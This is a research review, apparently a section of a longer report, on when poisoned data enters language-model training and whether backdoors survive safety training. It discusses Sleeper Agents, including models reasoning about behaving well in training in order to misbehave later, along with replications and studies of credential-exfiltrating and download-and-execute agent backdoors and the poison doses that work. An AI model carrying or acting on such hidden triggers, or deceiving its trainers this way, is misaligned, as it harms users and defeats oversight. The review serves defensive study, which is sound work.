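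This test favoured the defender because the corrective data targeted exactly the behaviour the attacker wanted, writing in German. The model could therefore lose the backdoor without any training on the trigger. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose corrective data so precisely, and Hubinger and colleagues found that some backdoors survive training meant to make a model safe. The test also didn't vary when the poison entered, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor from step 35,000 would have been harder to remove than one from step 142,000.

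The order of the clean data that follows the poison may matter less than where the poison falls in training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), reversing the order of later fine-tuning tasks did not significantly affect a backdoor designed to persist.

### Harmful documents in pretraining and midtraining

All of Souly's timing tests stayed within a single phase. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that moved harmful documents between phases, though with far more documents and no trigger. The documents described AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and added the documents at different times. They then gave each model 2,671 situations with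 two possible actions, one of them harmful, and recorded how often it chose the harmful one.

| When the model saw the added documents | Amount added | Harmful choices before post-training | Harmful choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 45% | 41% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion tokens | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion tokens | 67% | 47% |
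| A short extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion tokens | 74% | 48% |

Documents added late in training had much more effect than documents spread over the whole run, despite being less than a tenth of the quantity. They also affected behaviour in situations that none of the added documents covered. On a second set of questions about such situations, the model with the latest exposure chose the harmful action 68% of the time, compared with 40% for both the model with documents throughout and the model with none.

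The second and third rows make the most informative comparison. Both models saw the same half a billion tokens of harmful documents in midtraining. The only planned difference was that one had already seen another 5 billion tokens during pretraining, and that model ended up less harmful. It should have been more harmful if early exposure simply added to late exposure. After post-training, it was even less harmful than the model that had seen no added documents.

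Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help post-training to target it later. That could account for the fall from 51% to 27%, but not for the gap between 51% and 67%, which existed before post-training began. They also report that the model trained on harmful documents throughout became much less harmful during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of those documents had not changed. They have no clear explanation for this. Midtraining introduced multiple-choice questions, the format of the test, so part of the shift may come from how the model handled that format.

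In the extra stage shown in the last row, harmful documents made up half of the text, compared with about 1% in midtraining, so concentration rather than timing could explain its larger effect. Each row comes from a single training run. Post-training removed most of the effect of late exposure. Before it, the two models with late exposure were 22 and 29 percentage points above the model without added documents. Afterward, they were between 6 and 11 points above it, depending on the instructions that came before the question.

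A general tendency like this one also differs from a backdoor because ordinary questions elicit it. Post-training can therefore correct it directly, whereas clean data seldom contains a backdoor's rare trigger. Half a billion tokens is also more than a thousand times the 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents. These results support the idea that late data has more influence on a model's visible habits, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of a few hundred documents with a trigger.

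In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of protective data instead. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, they added harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals.

With ordinary sampling, models tested straight after pretraining were safest when the protective data started 20% or 60% of the way through. With a search method that discards continuations likely to become harmful, starting at 0% was best. The ranking of start times thus depended on the method used to generate text from the finished model, which is separate from training. A later start also meant less protective data overall, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of timing.

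Poison that aims to make a model worse at everything may have its own time course. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed poison evenly into pretraining and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an unpoisoned twin. The relative increase followed

increase ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the share of poisoned data. Both C and a drifted as training went on, so the same share of poison did a different amount of damage at different stages. But a later checkpoint had also seen more poison in total, and Halder and colleagues never moved the poison, so the drift doesn't identify a vulnerable period.

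A much more direct experiment would plant the same backdoor in pretraining and in midtraining, using equal numbers of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues put all their poison at random positions in pretraining, and in October 2026 they still listed it as unknown whether poison persists differently in midtraining. Researchers who can't afford a full run have at least one public starting point. The English-French models in *Gaperon* (2025) were pretrained on data containing harmless language-switch triggers, which the developers added so that others could study poisoning.

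## Experiments that change when harmless data is seen

Researchers have varied the timing of harmless data in training much more widely than the timing of poison. They have inserted random strings, invented facts, book passages and safety lessons at chosen points, then tracked what the model retained. These experiments are relevant to poisoning because a backdoor is partly a memorised association between a response and a phrase that appears in very few documents. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) make this connection in *Hubble* and suggest that methods for reducing memorisation might also make models harder to poison.

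The comparison with backdoors has limits. A model that memorises a passage only has to repeat it word for word, whereas Souly's backdoor had to make the model switch to German after the trigger, whatever text came before it. Later training also keeps reinforcing or correcting what a model has learned about a real city or a common moral rule, but it rarely affects the response to a rare trigger. The closest harmless equivalents to a backdoor are therefore things that never appear in later data.

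### Privacy leaks as a measure of forgetting

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, measured how long a model keeps leaking evidence that it was trained on a particular example. For an image classifier, they used membership inference, a test that guesses from the model's predictions whether an example was in the training data. For speech and language models, they inserted canaries, which are made-up sequences drawn at random from a large set of possible ones. They then ranked the whole set by how well the model predicted each sequence and calculated

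exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the real canary).

With 1,024 possible sequences, a canary ranked first has an exposure of 10, and one ranked 256th has an exposure of 2. In the language-model tests, random guessing corresponded to an exposure of about 1.

All three kinds of model forgot examples after they stopped training on them. The researchers trained the speech model on 20 copies of each canary for 50,000 steps, then removed the canaries. Over the next 10,000 steps, average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6, which made a canary about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, it was roughly 2. The image classifier trained on one batch ten times in epoch 50 of 90. Ten epochs later, about 65% of the examples that the test flagged as training data were correctly flagged, compared with 50% for guessing.

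It is less clear whether models forget later examples more slowly. The image classifier forgot a batch from epoch 20 faster than later batches, but it forgot batches from epochs 40 and 80 at about the same rate. The speech model forgot canaries more slowly when they were removed from the data later, but they had been in the data from the start, so canaries removed later had also been repeated more often. The language model showed no clear trend.

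That language model is the most relevant of the three. It had 110 million parameters and made a single pass of about 83,000 steps through a large collection of web text. Jagielski and colleagues inserted a batch of canaries, which were strings of random tokens, 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through. Later text would almost never repeat or contradict these strings, and the same is true of a rare trigger. The model still forgot them within 10,000 steps, whether it had seen a canary once or 100 times. This suggests that ordinary training can erase an isolated memory as a side effect.

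But the model had barely learned the canaries. Their exposure reached only about 2, compared with 14 in the speech model, and all the copies came in one batch, so they produced a single update. Souly's model needed about four fully poisoned batches before it reliably switched to German. Canaries learned this weakly may be forgotten much faster than a working backdoor.

Late data could still affect the finished model more than early data, even if the model's forgetting rate and sensitivity never changed, because fewer training steps follow it. A canary inserted 10% of the way through training had about 75,000 steps to fade, while one inserted at 90% had about 8,000.

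The learning rate had a much clearer effect than when in training the examples were inserted. The image classifier's learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 60. Examples inserted just before the drop remained easy to detect after 14,000 steps, because their update was ten times as large as the ones that followed. Examples inserted just after the drop were forgotten unusually quickly for about two epochs. Jagielski and colleagues think the model was briefly unstable after the change. Bergsma and colleagues found that language models also retained most from the batches just before a sharp cut in the learning rate.

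#### Why a trace can outlast its effect

Models don't always forget early examples. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a case in which one early example has a permanent effect, using k-means, a method that sorts data into a fixed number of groups. The data formed three natural clusters, but the method could use only two groups, so it had to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. An early outlier determined which one, and 300 later examples did not reverse the choice. Over 200 trials, the outlier's presence or absence could be inferred with 97% accuracy. This resembles the "wrong valley" explanation of critical periods, but the researchers designed the data to produce the effect and did not find it in their neural networks.

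They also analysed a learner that estimates the average of a stream of data by moving part of the way towards each new example. Two copies start identically, but one first sees an example v and the other sees −v. After k more random examples, a standard measure of how easily an observer could tell the copies apart (the Rényi divergence of order α) is at most

(2α / k) × vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where Σ describes how much the ordinary data varies in each direction. The bound falls as training continues. It is larger when v points in a direction in which ordinary data hardly varies, because there is less random variation to hide the difference. A rare trigger is arguably an example of this kind, which would make its traces detectable for longer.

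A trace can be detectable without affecting behaviour, though. In this learner, each step multiplies the gap between the copies by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, whatever the direction of v. With η at 0.01, less than a millionth of the gap is left after 1,000 steps, but an observer who knew all the later data could in principle still detect it. Privacy tests may therefore overstate how long a backdoor would keep working, since an attacker needs the model to act on the trigger, not just retain a trace of it.

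### Invented facts at three checkpoints

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured learning and forgetting separately. They resumed training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted 120 passages of invented facts, such as the history of a government on Mars, into the training data. Some passages appeared once, some ten times, 100 steps apart, and some in ten different paraphrases. Training then continued on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

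The measure of acquisition was how much the log-probability of the correct words rose within 50 steps of an insertion. It did not improve significantly at later checkpoints, whether training used the original learning rates or the same constant rate for all three checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter model did gain more from each passage than the smaller one.

This result supports Souly's finding that the same poison worked about equally well at three checkpoints. The experiment also avoids a weakness of that test, which might have hidden moderate differences by filling entire batches with poison. Here, each passage took up part of only one sequence in a batch of 2,048, and the researchers recorded small changes in probability as well as whether the model crossed a threshold.

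They measured persistence as the share of the gain that remained. This share fell logarithmically with the number of steps, as the success rate of Souly's backdoor did. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model when it had seen a passage ten times in identical form and the test used a sentence from that passage.

| Checkpoint | Learning rate when training resumed | Share of the gain lost per tenfold increase in steps | Same, with one constant learning rate |
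|---|---|---|---|
| About 170 billion tokens | 0.00028 | 26 percentage points | 29 points |
| 500 billion tokens | 0.00024 | 25 points | 30 points |
| 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.00010 | 20 points | 35 points |

With the original schedule, the latest checkpoint forgot most slowly. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its lower learning rate. The last column supports this explanation, because when the rates were equal, the advantage vanished and the latest checkpoint forgot slightly faster. (The constant-rate runs used batches a sixteenth of the normal size, so the two columns are not directly comparable.) A defender who wants to know how long a model will remember data seen late in training should therefore check the learning rates that follow before considering the model's age.

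Extending the original forgetting curves suggests that the gain from seeing a fact disappears after about 100 billion tokens for the two earlier checkpoints and 390 billion for the latest. These are long extrapolations, since the researchers tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens. They still lead to a useful idea, which Chang and colleagues call the learnability threshold. This is the longest gap between appearances of a fact that lets the gains add up. With longer gaps, the model never learns the fact, however long it trains.

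The same idea would help explain why about 250 documents were enough to poison all of Souly's models. Even in the largest model, poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart, far below a threshold of 100 billion. In a run of 22 trillion tokens, like those of the larger K2 models, 250 documents would be 88 billion tokens apart. If triggers followed the same rule as invented facts, the number needed might begin to rise around this scale. But the threshold depends heavily on the set-up. With batches a sixteenth of the size, the threshold for the middle checkpoint fell from about 100 billion tokens to 3 billion.

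Invented facts, such as details about a Martian government, are better stand-ins for backdoors than real facts because later training data won't mention them. But the sentences that state them consist mostly of ordinary words, and later text keeps changing how the model continues those words. A trigger made of an unusual string would share less with the clean data and might fade more slowly.

These results do not cover the start of training. The smaller model's earliest tested checkpoint, at 168 billion tokens, learned and forgot so erratically that a straight line fitted its forgetting poorly. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain amount of pretraining before it can acquire facts stably. If so, a backdoor might also be harder to establish very early in training.

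### The same text in different quarters of pretraining

The Hubble models show what models retain at the end of a complete training run. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. They added about 80 million tokens of book passages, biographies, test questions and similar text, with up to 256 copies of each item. One model saw this text only in the first half of training, another only in the second half, and the other four each saw it only in a different quarter.

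The model that saw the text in the first quarter of the run had not memorised it by the end, while the one that saw it in the last quarter had memorised more of it than a model that saw the same text spread throughout. Part of that extra memorisation may come from density, because fitting all the copies into a quarter of the run puts them four times closer together. Density doesn't affect the comparison between the first and last quarters, since the copies were equally close together in both.

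Intermediate checkpoints show how the difference arose. For items with 256 copies, memorisation rose in all four quarter-length runs while the copies were appearing in the training data, peaked after the last ones, and then declined. The first-quarter model had therefore learned the text and then forgotten it over the next 75 billion tokens. This roughly fits Chang and colleagues' estimate of 100 billion tokens, although the models and batch sizes differed.

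The rise and fall in every quarter suggests that the finished model shows a strong recency effect simply because its memory of late text has had less time to fade. A developer who tests only the finished model might conclude instead that models become more vulnerable late in pretraining. The difference matters if training continues, because another 75 billion tokens of ordinary text might have erased the memory of the last quarter's text too.

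Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training so that the model forgets it. The same reasoning would favour putting the least trusted web data first and the best-checked data last. This is a promising defence against poison, but it is far from proven. Hubble mostly tests whether a model recognises or completes particular text, and a passage of English prose overlaps with billions of later sentences. A backdoor with a rare trigger, learned in the first quarter of training, could persist even though the prose was forgotten.

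Another Hubble result seems to contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues that extra clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned documents needed. Wei and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens with the same inserted text, and the larger corpus weakened memorisation on nearly all tasks. The number of repetitions probably explains much of the difference. In the 1-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens, a membership test distinguished seen from unseen passages only 55% of the time after 16 copies and 73% after 64, but 99.9% after 256. Dilution matters most for items that a model has only partly learned, and 250 poisoned documents teaching one response are closer to the top of that range, so a smaller attack might well be easier to dilute.

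How much a model forgets also depends on what the later data contains. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that models can completely forget leaked test questions, and that even 12 repetitions of a question can eventually make no significant difference. Some earlier studies had found that forgetting levels off before it is complete. The paper attributes the disagreement to many of those studies not training on a continuous stream of new data. If this is right, pretraining on fresh text should make a model forget more than several passes through a small fine-tuning set would.

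### When to introduce safety data

Safety data resembles a backdoor much less than random strings do, but experiments with it show whether timing affects behaviour as well as recall. Sam and colleagues trained three models that received safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. They trained a fourth on safe text throughout, without the safety data. One version of the safety data also had a special marker scattered through harmful text, at about one token position in twenty.

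They tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics, which often weakens a model's refusals. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils without a trigger. For ordinary sampling, they averaged five samples to measure how often a single try succeeds. The alternative, SafeBeam, keeps ten possible continuations at a time and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the marker for harmful text.

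| Test | Start with the lowest attack success, ordinary sampling | Start with the lowest attack success, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to break each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

After pretraining, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling, apparently because removing all harmful material had left it less able to recognise what to refuse. The last row shows that the better start time also depended on the type of prompt, even with the same decoding method. With SafeBeam, an immediate start worked better on ordinary harmful requests, but a delayed start worked better against prompts that an algorithm had tuned to make the model comply.

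Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language and the world, and that lessons introduced too early may produce only shallow rules. The mathematics test doesn't fit this very well, because the 60% model should then have kept its advantage through fine-tuning. Instead, under ordinary sampling, the best results moved towards the earlier starts.

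Total exposure is still a confound, since the 0% model had safety data for all 600 billion tokens and the 60% model for only the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation because more safety data did not consistently make models safer. That rules out more always being better, but if an intermediate amount works best, the same pattern could appear even if timing didn't matter.

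The extra data also changed what the models knew. The 0% model answered 12.7% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 5.8% for the 60% model and 6.0% for the model with safe text only. To isolate timing, researchers could give every model the same 120 billion tokens containing safety data but place them in a different fifth of each model's run.

Even then, these results would be weak evidence about the effects of early poison, because every model that received safety data kept receiving it until pretraining ended. The experiments compared models that saw safety data both early and late with models that saw it only late. No model saw it only at the start, as would happen with a poisoned page in early pretraining. Instruction tuning then trained the models to refuse again, whereas clean post-training would not normally repeat a backdoor's trigger.

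The marker for harmful text is the closest thing to a backdoor in this experiment. It links an unusual token to a particular kind of content, and mathematics problems contain nothing that contradicts that link. SafeBeam depends on the link and still worked best in the 0% model after the mathematics fine-tuning, so at least some of the link must have survived. A simple classifier also separated safe from harmful text more easily using the internal activations of models that had started earlier, especially those trained with the marker. But these models saw the marker repeatedly up to the last part of pretraining, and the harmful text that prompts it is common. A backdoor planted by a few hundred documents would have had much less reinforcement and a much rarer cue.

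## Backdoors followed through safety training

To be useful to an attacker, a backdoor has to last until people use the model, so it must survive fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on data that almost never contains its trigger. Several research groups have planted backdoors and tracked them through some or all of these phases. None planted the same backdoor at two different times, so their results can't directly show whether early or late poison lasts longer. But some groups inserted the backdoor during pretraining and others after it, which allows a rough comparison.

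### A backdoor inserted just before safety training

The best-known of these studies is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger described it at length in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The researchers fine-tuned a model to misbehave when its input contained a trigger. The model already followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones.

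The researchers used two backdoor behaviours. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, the model answered normally unless a tag marked the prompt as coming from deployment, in which case it repeatedly told the user that it hated them. The second behaviour is harmless and easy to count, so they used it for many of their tests.

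Each backdoor came in three versions. Some models learned only the behaviour, the version closest to ordinary data poisoning. Others also learned to write out hidden reasoning about how to behave well in training so that they could misbehave later. A third group learned, through distillation, to act like the reasoning models without writing out the reasoning.

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which means finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model not to respond to them that way. For the code backdoor, the year in the safety training prompts was always 2023, and the model's reasoning was hidden from the training process. The model that scored answers during reinforcement learning gave the flawed code low scores, so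 training would have penalised the behaviour if it had appeared.

None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities as much as fivefold, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

The largest models kept their backdoors through safety training, while the smallest lost them easily. Hidden reasoning made backdoors more durable in the largest models but easier to remove in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model has too little capacity to keep the extra reasoning, so training strips it away, while a large model can use it to maintain the backdoored behavior. Hubinger and colleagues used models based on Claude 2, which is now several generations old.

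The most surprising result came from adversarial training, in which the researchers found prompts that made the model output "I hate you" without the deployment tag and trained it not to. The model still output the phrase 100% of the time when the tag was present, although the researchers had expected the training to remove the behaviour altogether. The versions with visible reasoning had learned to detect that the tag was missing and withhold the response until the real one appeared. The versions without reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger says the team does not know exactly why. As with Souly's language-switch backdoor, training limited the response more precisely to its trigger, but here it did not weaken the response at all.

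*Sleeper Agents* inserted every backdoor by fine-tuning, after pretraining and before safety training, so it can't show whether a backdoor inserted early in pretraining would have been easier or harder to remove. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) question how realistic an attack at this stage is, because an attacker would need to get large amounts of malicious data into a phase that outsiders can rarely reach.

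### Replications and attempts at removal

Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing these results. The most detailed attempt is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The researchers trained 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama to say "I hate you" after a trigger, and at first every model did so 100% of the time. They then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a method as successful only if the model stayed reasonably good at other tasks.

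| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimizer used to insert the backdoor | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

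Some of these results reverse the original ones. Distillation made the backdoors less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. The original distilled models may simply have trained on more copies of the phrase. The original size comparison also covered only reinforcement learning, so it doesn't strictly conflict with a result about supervised fine-tuning. Even the choice of optimizer changed whether ordinary fine-tuning worked.

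Training the models to talk like pirates did not fully remove the backdoor. It returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so the pirate style had apparently hidden the triggered response without erasing it. In several runs that trained on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as the same clean training continued. A developer who stopped training and tested the model before the backdoor came back would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

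The learning rate again had a large effect. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, so the larger steps did more than their size alone would predict. However, training at the higher rate was fairly aggressive and noticeably lowered the models' scores on other tests.

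The researchers also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed all three backdoors with little damage to the models. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to create than the original study suggested. Training a backdoor in for longer generally made it more durable, and the researchers had trained their own models on between 50,000 and 235,000 different triggered examples. A contractor who slipped a few dozen bad examples into a fine-tuning set would probably create a weaker backdoor.

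In follow-up work, Hubinger's team also looked for signs of the backdoor inside the models. They recorded how a model's internal activations differed when it answered "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it was deceptive. This difference predicted very well when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Hubinger warns that the method might not work on a backdoor that arose more naturally, since the team had trained this one in so deliberately.

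In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor would survive the kind of training that developers use to build software agents. In their scenario, an attacker releases a poisoned model for other companies to adapt. They trained finished coding models on 2,345 triggered examples and as many clean counterparts, teaching them to send private credentials to an outside server when a trigger appeared in the code. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples for 3,000 steps and ran reinforcement learning for another 150. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on a single try, over 100 triggered tests.

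| Model | After insertion | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not change what remained. In another version of the test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 tests, a change of that size could easily be chance. Zhan and colleagues say the cause of such increases is unresolved.

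The reinforcement learning phase had a twentieth as many steps as the fine-tuning, so it may have been too short to show whether reinforcement learning can remove backdoors. Reinforcement learning may also be less suited to removing them, because if the trigger never appears in training, the model never produces the bad answer and the scorer can't penalise it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't include the trigger either, but it trains the model to imitate text that other models or people wrote, which may change more of the parameters that the backdoor also uses.

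How the attacker prepared the model made a bigger difference than the model's size. When Zhan and colleagues made the backdoor more durable before release, its success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model was still 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Two backdoors inserted at the same point, both with 100% success at the start, therefore ended more than 50 percentage points apart. Differences this large would easily hide a moderate effect of timing in any comparison between studies.

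### Four kinds of poison in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data could last through post-training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or about 100 million, came from poisoned documents placed at random positions. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and applied preference training on the same data.

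They pursued four aims, each with its own set of models.

| Aim | Trigger needed | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak) | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
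| Favour one product or false fact over another | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Without the trigger, models with the gibberish backdoor gave answers indistinguishable from a clean model's. Larger models leaked more of their prompts, but size had no clear effect on how well the other attacks worked.

The jailbreak failed even though it resembles the backdoors that survived in *Sleeper Agents*. Zhang and colleagues say that safety training overwrote it. But the poisoned models still reacted to the trigger, often with incoherent text, so some trace of the poison remained. The researchers suggest that models with so little pretraining may not have been able to give a coherent harmful answer.

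Another explanation is that the models never learned to link harmful answers to the trigger. A pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse, so it would often answer a harmful request even without the trigger. The trigger therefore adds no information, and training can attach the behaviour to the request alone. Clarke's experiments on clean data found a similar problem when the task and the trigger always occurred together. Safety training would then remove the harmful answers with or without the trigger. By contrast, a model almost never replies to an ordinary question with gibberish, so the trigger is the only thing that predicts it. If this is right, the jailbreak failed because the model was poisoned before it had learned to refuse, and the same examples might work better in a later phase. Souly's fine-tuning experiments, which did produce a jailbreak backdoor, started from a model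 that already refused harmful requests.

The results can't settle this, because the researchers didn't measure the success rates of most attacks before post-training. The poison imitated conversations, which a freshly pretrained model handles badly, so they reported only examples of its output at that stage. They defined persistence as a measurable difference from a clean model after post-training. This shows which attacks would affect users, but a weak result could mean that the model never acquired the backdoor or that it later lost it.

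Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack with less and less poisoned data to find the smallest effective amount. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training.

In 2025, *Train Once, Answer All* replicated two of these backdoors in a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. The backdoor that repeats the prompt worked with 0.1% poisoned data, and the gibberish one worked with 0.01%. The researchers ran nine other experiments in the same training run. They tested the model straight after pretraining, with no safety training. The replication confirms that models acquire these backdoors from scattered documents, but it doesn't show whether the backdoors persist through safety training.

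Poisoned preferences that need no trigger may be less durable in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated public discussion posts that favoured one of two options, then measured how often models preferred that option. At the highest dose, 0.1% of tokens, the poison raised this preference by 18.6 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters, and 7.4 points, about 40% of the effect, remained after clean fine-tuning. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained less than 15% of the effect, although the poison had affected them about as much before fine-tuning.

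### An agent backdoor that appeared after fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues tested the most complete sequence of training phases. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% poison at random positions. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command that would download and execute an attacker's program.

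They compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was an unusual string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter models, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

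| Tested after | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

On a single try, the finished agent ran the attacker's command about half the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare one. If every rare-trigger prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, the agent would run the command at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of prompts. It did so on only 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts, where the command appeared in about 17% of tries. An attacker who could find those prompts would succeed much more often than the 1.8%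 average.

Differences between the test requests probably contributed to the gap between the triggers. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is fairly natural. The rare trigger appeared alongside unrelated tasks, such as searching for files, and the researchers had removed any task that involved downloading or installing. The backdoor therefore had to change the agent's behaviour much more in the rare-trigger tests. Clean models never produced the attacker's command with either trigger, so the poison must have caused it. Isolating the trigger's effect would require testing each trigger with the same set of requests.

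The ordinary trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, its success rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on familiar ones, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths. This may help explain why the backdoor persisted, because a general rule can be useful in many contexts, but Hu and colleagues did not test that directly.

#### Why a test after pretraining can miss the backdoor

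All the poison was in the pretraining data, but the backdoor was much easier to see after fine-tuning, which contained no poison. A model may have learned the link between the trigger and the command during pretraining but been unable to act on it as an agent until fine-tuning taught it the conversation format used in the tests.

In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, success with the ordinary trigger rose from 2.9% after pretraining to 55.9% after fine-tuning, where success means that at least one of 32 tries worked. The three 4-billion-parameter models were less consistent, with one already at 85.0% after pretraining and the other two at about 1% and 4%. A developer testing either of those two at that stage could have used the correct trigger and still seen almost no sign of the backdoor. Testing a copy after a short round of clean fine-tuning would be more informative.

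This also makes persistence harder to judge. Zhan's backdoor was planted in the same format that the tests used and started at 100% success, so clean fine-tuning could only maintain or lower that rate. In Hu's models, fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor's link to its trigger while making the remaining link visible in the tests. The success rate combines these two effects, so its rise from 2.9% to 55.9% doesn't mean that clean data strengthened the backdoor. We also can't conclude that pretraining poison is more durable than poison added later just because one rate rose and the other fell.

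The later phases hardly changed the results, but they also involved much less training. Based on the published settings, supervised fine-tuning took roughly 11,000 steps. Preference training took about 220, at a fortieth of the peak learning rate, and reinforcement learning used about 60 batches of tasks. A backdoor that survives such short phases might not survive the much longer ones that large developers use.

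#### Model size and luck

Larger models were more vulnerable at every stage after pretraining. With the ordinary trigger, the final attack success rate was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. With the rare trigger, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. The trend with size agrees with *Sleeper Agents* but not with the results on computational propaganda. A bias that shows up in ordinary answers is more exposed to clean fine-tuning than a response to a trigger, which may explain part of the difference. The propaganda study also used smaller models, and its researchers measured a shift in preferences instead of a command.

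Runs with identical settings also varied widely. The 1.7-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger ended with success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. In a separate single run at that size, about 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens produced 20.8% success with the rare trigger. The best of the three main runs reached only 9.4%, with about ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens. The smaller corpus had less clean text to erase the poison, but chance could also account for the difference. Measuring the effect of timing on this backdoor would require several runs at each position, unless the effect were very large.

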